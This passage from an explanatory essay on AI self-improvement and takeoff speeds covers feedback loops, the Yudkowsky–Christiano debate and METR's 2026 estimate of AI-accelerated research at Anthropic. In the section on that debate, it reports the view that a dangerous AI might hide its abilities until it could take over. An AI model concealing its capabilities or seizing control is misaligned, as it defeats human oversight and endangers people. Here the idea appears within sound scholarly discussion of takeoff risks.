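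Ord thinks the time for one trip around the feedback loop could fall a long way, but probably not to nearly zero. If so, growth couldn't reach infinity on a finite date, as it would on a hyperbolic curve. If each trip brings the same percentage gain, progress speeds up while the trips get shorter, then settles into exponential growth at a higher rate. That could still be very dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, even without further acceleration.

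### The loops beyond software

Progress outside software could also contribute to an explosion. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. The gains in the table are their estimates of how far each could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other software | About three months to train a model | 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
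| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | 65% | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Controls robots that build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | A further 100,000-fold |

They expect companies to automate software research first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data from their own work. Chip designers often learn from one another through long apprenticeships, so their skills are harder to record. Automating factories also requires advanced robots.

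Davidson and colleagues think the slowest loop, in which robots build robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can do this, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build. Any improvement in robot design then pushes the returns above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to obtain. The loops also reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

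Slow feedback outside software is therefore a stronger objection to a sudden explosion than to a gradual one. If software research can't sustain an explosion by itself, chips and robots might still do so, but over years instead of months. The percentages are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

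Better AI also earns more revenue, which companies spend on more chips and data, and this feedback loop has already started. Cunningham and colleagues find that such economic feedback could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the software loop couldn't do so alone.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop while people still do much of the research. Their calculation has three parts:

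1. They put r at 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles software efficiency.
2. Doubling software efficiency raises an AI's ECI score by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. That works out at roughly 15% more effort per point.

They then compared this with Anthropic's experience. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain in April 2026, which works out to about 9% per point, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

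The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower one would strengthen the conclusion. But 9% is an average over a period when the effect was increasing, and the latest points may have been worth more. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7% if r is 2.1, as the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, and 9% would then be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

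Naam (2026) uses this economic model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks that returns to AI research diminish sharply and that just keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be one of the things needed to stop progress from slowing.

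Naam's estimate leaves a much larger gap than the original calculation, where 9% is more than half of the required 15%. If the rest of that calculation is right and the loop is five to ten times too weak, AI multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, not by four. This isn't an extreme view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a company's research speeds up less than its engineers do if it also has to wait for experiments.

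Naam's case is therefore fairly strong as a description of the loop in September 2026. It is weaker as a forecast, because a loop too weak to accelerate progress with today's AI could become strong enough as AI does more of the research. Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Two of the economists behind the model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that an acceleration might fizzle out for many reasons, but that the evidence for none of them was overwhelming.

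### Automating tasks and automating research

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who writes on Substack as aisnakeoil, doubts that automating research tasks will speed up progress as much as people expect. In a September 2026 response to Anthropic's figures on how far AI had automated the company's research, he argued that handing every task to AI doesn't automate the whole process, and that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress.

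His main example is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected the amount of software to explode, and engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off.

Narayanan, writing as aisnakeoil, expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so to keep limiting how fast a project can go. He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

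Cunningham and colleagues show how automating only part of the research could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computation. If AI reduces the computation for one step a thousandfold but can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient.

Narayanan's argument is convincing as long as people still have to connect the tasks, but it doesn't refute Good's, which assumes a machine that can connect them too. The disagreement is about whether AI will learn to do this. The software example is some evidence that connecting tasks is harder to automate than the tasks themselves. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a company can more easily measure whether a new training method works than whether users are better off.

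### Feedback that fades

AI doesn't have to do all the research before feedback can matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a research organisation that can include people, and asks whether a small improvement leads to further improvements larger or smaller than itself. Its **recursive reproduction number** is:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and other steps to reach the next system. σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. Each improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles when R is above 1, but its effects fade when R is below 1. In the simple case of full automation and fixed hardware, where every gain reaches the next system, R equals the returns parameter r.

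Feedback can still speed up progress when R is below 1. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, the total gain is 2.5 times the original one. AI then makes a large difference, but progress still depends on a steady supply of new improvements from people or extra resources.

The paper simulates several strengths of feedback. The table gives the time from the start of each simulation.

| Feedback | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
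|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years | 72 years |
| R always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years | 53 years |
| R slightly above 1 for a while | 13 years | 25 years | 12 years |
| R well above 1 for a while | 8.4 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| Strongest feedback tested | 4.5 years | 5 years | Under 6 months |

These times aren't forecasts. The paper sets the simulation without feedback to reach AGI in 24 years, to match surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback. The comparison still shows that feedback has a larger effect on later milestones. Feedback that never amplifies itself brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by 22.

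Amplification also ends in every simulation where it occurs, because research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. A new method could raise that limit and start another period of amplification. In the second-weakest case with feedback, R falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives, but AGI still comes 11 years earlier than without feedback.

Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1. In the model, more money, people or chips can speed up research without changing R, because they make both the gains and the growing difficulty arrive sooner. R can also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary. To find out whether R is above 1, researchers would have to measure how much each new AI improves the research that produces the next one.

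Measuring R inside one company might not be enough. Companies copy one another's ideas, hire one another's staff and use the same tools, so an improvement at one can speed up research at the others. In the model, R can therefore be above 1 for the whole industry even when it is below 1 at every company.

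## Whether self-improvement implies a date

Assuming that AI will reach a point where each improvement leads to larger ones doesn't establish when it will get there, so a forecaster who wants a date for superintelligence has to find one elsewhere. People often miss this because several different ideas about the future share the name "singularity".

### Three schools of thought

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky separated these ideas into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

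| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
| Event Horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about the future once such minds exist. |
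| Intelligence Explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, so AI quickly becomes superintelligent. |

Only the strong form of Accelerating Change implies dates. The strong form of Intelligence Explosion implies a speed, because progress would depend on the speed of transistors instead of neurons, but it doesn't imply a year.

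Yudkowsky thought the three schools' core claims supported one another but their strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. On Vinge's view, people can't predict what such minds will do, and on Good's, progress will leave the old curve once those minds do the research. Vinge's and Good's schools also conflict with each other, since a forecast that AI will rapidly become superintelligent is a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist.

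The conflict with Accelerating Change begins only once AI outperforms human researchers. A forecaster can consistently use a trend to date that point and then expect an intelligence explosion to break the trend.

### Start date plus duration

The arrival date of superintelligence is the sum of two terms:

arrival date = date when strong feedback starts + time from then until superintelligence

"Strong feedback" here means recursive self-improvement that keeps progress accelerating. Good's argument constrains only what happens after a sufficiently capable machine exists, not when that machine will arrive. Eth and Davidson make a modern version of this claim, that the first AI able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better AI within months. Someone could accept this claim and expect that first AI in 2028 or in 2090.

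A worked example shows what the second term can and can't provide. Suppose AI capability, on some scale, takes six months to double once strong feedback starts, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If that fraction is below 1, the total time for any number of doublings stays below this limit:

limit = length of first doubling / (1 − fraction)

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Limit for all doublings |
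|---|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | 27 months | 30 months |
| 90% as long as the last | 39 months | 60 months |
| 100% as long as the last | 60 months | None |

For software alone, these fractions correspond to a returns parameter r of about 1.5, about 1.2 and exactly 1. Real progress would hit physical limits before completing infinitely many doublings, but reaching superintelligence presumably takes only a finite number. Even in the last row, where progress never accelerates, capability grows about a thousandfold in five years.

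The formula doesn't include a starting date. At 80%, strong feedback reaches its limit two and a half years after it starts, whether it starts in January 2028 or January 2050.

Yudkowsky once dated the start of a series like this to 2021, in an early version of his calculation that each doubling of computer speed would halve the time to the next. To get that date, he needed the speed of existing computers, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, none of which comes from the idea of self-improvement.

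Uncertainty about when self-improvement starts can affect a forecast of superintelligence far more than uncertainty about how long it takes. Suppose a forecaster's 80% range is 2028 to 2060 for the start and one to five years for the duration. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence spans about 32 years and three months. Learning the exact duration would narrow that range by only about three months.

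The self-improvement claim still matters to someone who already has evidence about when takeoff will start. If strong feedback seems likely by 2030, a short takeoff would make superintelligence likely soon afterwards, while a long one could delay it by decades.

### When feedback starts gradually

The best objection to this argument is that AI helps with research before strong feedback starts, at first a little and then more, and this help brings the start closer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that the leading companies already use AI to speed up AI research and do so more as models improve. The two terms are therefore not independent, because both depend on how useful AI is in research.

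*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that useful early AI speeds up research directly and also attracts money, talent and computing power. Such AI also takes over other jobs, which frees people to work on AI.

Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to reach strong feedback. If AI's help grows in proportion to the progress made, so that research runs at the human pace at first and at four times that pace by the end, the time needed falls to about 4.6 years.

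If people working alone would need forty years, the same pattern of AI help reduces the wait to about 18.5 years. AI cuts the wait by 54% in both cases, but a forecaster who knows only that percentage can't tell whether the wait will be 4.6 years or 18.5. The objection is right that the two terms are linked, but self-improvement still doesn't supply a date, because forecasters need other evidence to estimate the length of the wait it shortens.

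The correction is small while AI does little of the work. If AI does its share of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, automating 20% of the tasks makes the work 1.25 times as fast, automating half makes it twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Gradual feedback therefore matters most if AI can do much of the research long before strong feedback starts, and very little if AI stays nearly useless for research until someone finds a missing idea. It also has less effect if the field already has all the money and people it can use.

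The comparison in the post's title depends on what we assume is the same in a gradual and a sudden takeoff. If the same amount of work remains in both, the gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner. But a commenter pointed out that we could instead assume AI gets halfway to AGI in the same year in both. A sudden takeoff might then cover the second half much faster than a gradual one.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the claim that slow takeoff means faster progress. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* includes a chart in which a gradual takeoff is ahead of a sudden one at every point. Yudkowsky would move the sudden curve to the left, so that it peaks soon after the gradual one starts to rise. People who expect a sudden takeoff often also think less work remains, so comparing the two views for a fixed amount of work leaves out part of the disagreement.

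### How models handle gradual feedback

One way to model gradual feedback is to replace the single start with a measured share of tasks. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Open Philanthropy, which published the full report, gives the approximate rule:

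takeoff time = distance / average speed

Distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years. If AI's help raised average growth to a hundredfold a year, it would last two. Davidson estimated that the takeoff would last about three years.

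The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI could reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and that by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. Including the work of these earlier systems brought the forecast arrival date closer. But the rule for takeoff time gives only an interval, so a forecaster needs separate evidence about when AI will reach 20%.

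Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR does produce a date, and it has only eight parameters, so it is easier to see where the date comes from. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation describes the feedback, in which people concentrate on the remaining tasks as f rises, so the same staff get more done. α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve. In the second equation, f rises with effective compute, C × S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains increase automation.

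Strong feedback has no separate starting date in this model, because f rises smoothly. Kwa instead assumes that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the research tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these growth rates imply that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

With middle values for the uncertain inputs, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years, which gives September 2031. The full model has a median of 2032 because it also includes slower growth in compute after 2029, software that gets harder to improve, and help from AI. If AI could do only 10% of the tasks in January 2026, the rough calculation gives summer 2033 instead.

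The forecast depends mostly on how hard software is to improve and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and says he probably can't test the model on earlier years, because AI did hardly any of the research before 2025.

Kwa's assumptions also rule out an intelligence explosion, because in the model AI never automates quite all of the research, and capability can't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. The model still forecasts 99% automation in the early 2030s. A forecaster can therefore predict an early date without expecting an explosion, and someone who does expect one may still have no date.

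### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden takeoff

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length, mainly about whether feedback starts gradually. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but gave about a one-in-three chance of a sudden one. Yudkowsky was much more confident that takeoff would be sudden.

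Christiano argued that if engineers can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version last year. So he expected AI that makes the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive years before AI that makes it grow by 100%.

His test therefore requires world output to double in four years before it first doubles in one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would visibly change the economy before the period of fastest growth.

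The result depends on how quickly AI output grows. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace people completely, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubled the total. Even slight growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as gradual.

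If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only half as much as humans. By then, total output has grown by about 50% in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as sudden. The technology grows smoothly in both cases, but a modest difference in its growth rate changes the result.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until very late. He thought regulation would delay useful products such as self-driving cars, while a dangerous AI wouldn't need anyone's permission to act. An AI that wanted to take over might also hide its abilities until it could succeed. Economic statistics could then look normal even while the technology improved steadily.

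He also doubted that steady technical progress produces steady gains in ability. Language models had improved fairly smoothly at predicting text, but nobody could tell from that trend when they would learn a particular skill. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky disliked these measurements, he should name others, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and Christiano would predict gradual progress in those too. This is a good way to test the theories, but Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a delay also apply to jobs and money.

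### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could produce a large gain. AI companies, by contrast, look for such gains. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire salespeople. Its sales would jump when it hired some, but most companies don't make this mistake.

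Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting one another, not for building nuclear reactors, yet the same brains were general enough for physics. He took this as evidence that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once. Christiano's answer considerably weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that companies will find every such change early, since they can only look for gains they know how to measure.

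Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in a similar way about self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where going from 0.999 to 1.001 new neutrons for each neutron makes an enormous difference.

As with Fermi's reactor, the delay between steps matters too. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, a quantity takes 693 generations to double. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, that is 173 years. Crossing the threshold causes a sudden change only if the cycle is very short or the factor soon rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expected both, since he thought AI would eventually rewrite itself without waiting for a company's next training run. That is possible, but the analogy with a chain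 reaction isn't evidence for it.

Alexander sided mostly with Christiano on this point. Junior researchers can do much of a laboratory's work but still need a professor for the hardest parts, so AI could plausibly do two-thirds of AI research before it does all of it. A sudden takeoff would require a wide range in which better AI helps very little, followed by a steep rise, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for that.

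### What each view implies about warning

In a gradual takeoff, people would see AI transforming the economy before it became powerful enough to be catastrophic. They could test weaker systems and pass laws, though they might have only a few years to do so. Shortly before a sudden takeoff, the conventional view might still be that transformative AI was thirty years away, and any safety methods would have to be ready before it arrived.

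Neither view gives a year. Christiano's test is about the order of two events, and someone could expect both this decade or both next century. But if he is right, dating a takeoff should get easier as it approaches, because its start will be visible in the economy. If Yudkowsky is right, dating it may stay nearly as hard as it is now until it happens.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions they disagreed about, because both expected steady growth for some time. They eventually bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Alexander had said that an AI win should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. A slight shift seems right, because faster progress in mathematics is compatible with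 either kind of takeoff.

Events in AI research have supported Christiano's view more clearly. AI has become useful to researchers well before it could replace them, which is the gradual onset he expected. But the boom in world output that he expected hasn't begun. If the first one-year doubling of output started in 2028, the takeoff would almost certainly be sudden by his test, because there wouldn't be time for a four-year doubling first. The sooner someone expects superintelligence to transform the economy, the more likely they should consider a sudden takeoff by this definition.

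CSET reports that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so even gradual progress inside these companies could give the public little warning.

### Why "no date" doesn't mean "not soon"

Superintelligence could be near even if nobody can predict when it will arrive. Some people infer from this uncertainty that it must be far away, but not knowing when a bus will come is no reason to think it won't come in the next five minutes.

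Confidence that something won't happen soon is a claim about timing. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive in the next ten years gives it an average chance of about 0.1% a year. If that chance stayed constant, the average wait would be about 1,000 years. Someone who thought it equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years would give it a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten.

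Yudkowsky made this point with a more extreme case. A forecast with a median of 50,000 years implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive within the next thousand years. Most people would consider that far too confident, even though the forecast's wide range makes it sound modest.

Yudkowsky also collected examples of inventors who expected their own inventions to take much longer than they did. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised the first one. These cases show that even leading experts may not recognise that something is close, but not that experts usually overestimate how long it will take. Yudkowsky's own early forecast of 2021 was too soon.

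To justify "not soon", a forecaster needs evidence that something necessary is missing and will take a long time to supply. The lack of an economic boom could be such evidence, but only for someone who thinks a boom has to come before superintelligence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years if takeoff is sudden and, because the boom hasn't started, no chance if it is gradual. With Christiano's one-in-three chance of a sudden takeoff, the overall probability is still about 3%.

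## The 2026 measurements of AI-accelerated research and the forecasts for 2027

To predict when self-improvement will become strong, a forecaster needs to know how much AI already speeds up AI research. People measure this in two ways. The **progress multiplier** is how many times faster AI improves because AI helps with the research. **Labour uplift** is how many times more research work people get done with AI. Labour uplift is the larger number, because people who work faster still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

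Outsiders had mostly relied on AI companies for information about their technology, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In November 2026, METR published an estimate based on unusually good access to one of those companies.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw figures on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

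The main measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
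| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers random error within one method of analysis. Across methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

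The unreleased models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once in early 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace, which Mowshowitz says someone could conclude from the public models alone. They also helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so its best models have less room to show improvement.

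### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

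Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

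METR's independence is a reason to give its judgement some weight. But the redacted evidence may be less conclusive than readers who can't see it might assume, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

Anthropic's own private estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put the figure just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July might already have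 crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### A delayed effect of better training

The published scores also fit explanations in which AI contributed much less. A comment on the forum LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), traces the ECI's 2024 speed-up to OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models (models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning) that year. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. A similar change came in late 2025, when their slope suddenly doubled and then stayed roughly constant.

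Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's speed-up a year later may therefore also have come from reinforcement learning. If so, the faster pace might last for a while, but there would be little reason to expect it to double again.

METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors helped at first and AI became the main cause later. But the slope has stayed roughly constant since late 2025, so AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the other factors faded. That could have happened, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

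dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version has a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It fits the scores quite well. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. This would be better evidence of continuing acceleration than a single change of slope, but dprkay accepts that the pattern could be noise.

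### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Capability is improving twice as fast. This treats a rise in benchmark scores as a reliable sign of a rise in effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training compute.
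2. Software is improving two to three times as fast. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to account for the whole speed-up. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, it must now improve 2.5 times as fast. If it supplied half, it must improve three times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
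3. Researchers are getting four to nine times as much done. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up.
4. Labour uplift is now perhaps ten. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. This assumes that the human workforce and experiment compute still grow at their old rates.
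5. If the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each gain in capability keeps raising labour uplift enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research.

Cotra compares a labour uplift of ten to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would give a smaller uplift, because the ten would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

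Cotra is surprised by how well her figure matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. But those reports came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing. The match therefore only weakly supports Cotra's figure, which she calls very uncertain.

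The last step depends on how quickly the acceleration compounds. Suppose, for example, that superintelligence requires ten years of progress at the old rate, and that progress is now twice as fast. The next year's worth of progress at the old rate would then take six months.

| After each old year of progress | Ten old years take |
|---|---|
| The pace doubles | 12 months |
| The pace rises by 41% | 20 months |
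| The pace stays the same | 5 years |

All three cases start from the doubling that METR reported, but that doubling doesn't show which case is right. The case in the last row would appear as a steeper straight line on METR's graph.

### Tadepalli's objection about experiments

Cotra's third step assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew at its usual rate. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, where he thinks it is very likely. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more experiments, so the company has a good reason to give them more compute.

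Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The labour uplift needed to speed up software progress depends heavily on the assumed level of experiment compute. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour uplift must be about 5.3 if experiment compute is on trend, 3 if it is at twice its trend level, and 1.7 if it is at four times its trend level.

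Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct help to researchers accounts for less than half of the acceleration. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on what the company did. Even with those incentives, Anthropic may not have added the compute if chips were scarce or it needed them to serve customers.

AI is also partly responsible for the extra experiments if Anthropic ran them because AI had made its researchers faster. But a company can shift computing power into experiments only until it has no other uses left to cut. After that, experiment compute can grow only as fast as total compute. Progress from such a shift is therefore weaker evidence of continuing acceleration than progress from better AI.

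Tadepalli also doubts that labour uplift is anywhere near ten. He once accepted a figure of seven, but then calculated that it would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both claims.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Under the same formula, that implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

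The OpenAI survey is a useful check because it asks people what they would trade, not how productive they feel. Its answers leave out part of AI's total effect because GPT-5.2 was already some help, and Anthropic's researchers may gain more from AI than OpenAI's do. But differences between two leading companies can't easily explain a gap between 1.3 and 12. Greenblatt had been sceptical of much smaller claims. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making everyone at Anthropic work four times as fast.

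Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public comparisons, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help were decisive, he would expect DeepMind to have fallen behind. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have much better models that they haven't released.

### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published the forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They estimated that METR's findings implied a progress multiplier of 1.7, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9.

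In their *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up research this much until about five months later, in spring 2027. By this measure, real progress was ahead of a scenario that many people had considered extreme. But Naam's comparison of time horizons on real work had put OpenAI and Google far behind the same scenario. Both results could be right, because they concern different companies and measures, but citing only one gives a misleading picture of how accurate the scenario has been.

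The forecasters were surprised. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people hadn't expected the result.

The group then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

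| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

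The forecast dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on figures from Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate or the staff's own reports. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, most of these forecasts will be too early.

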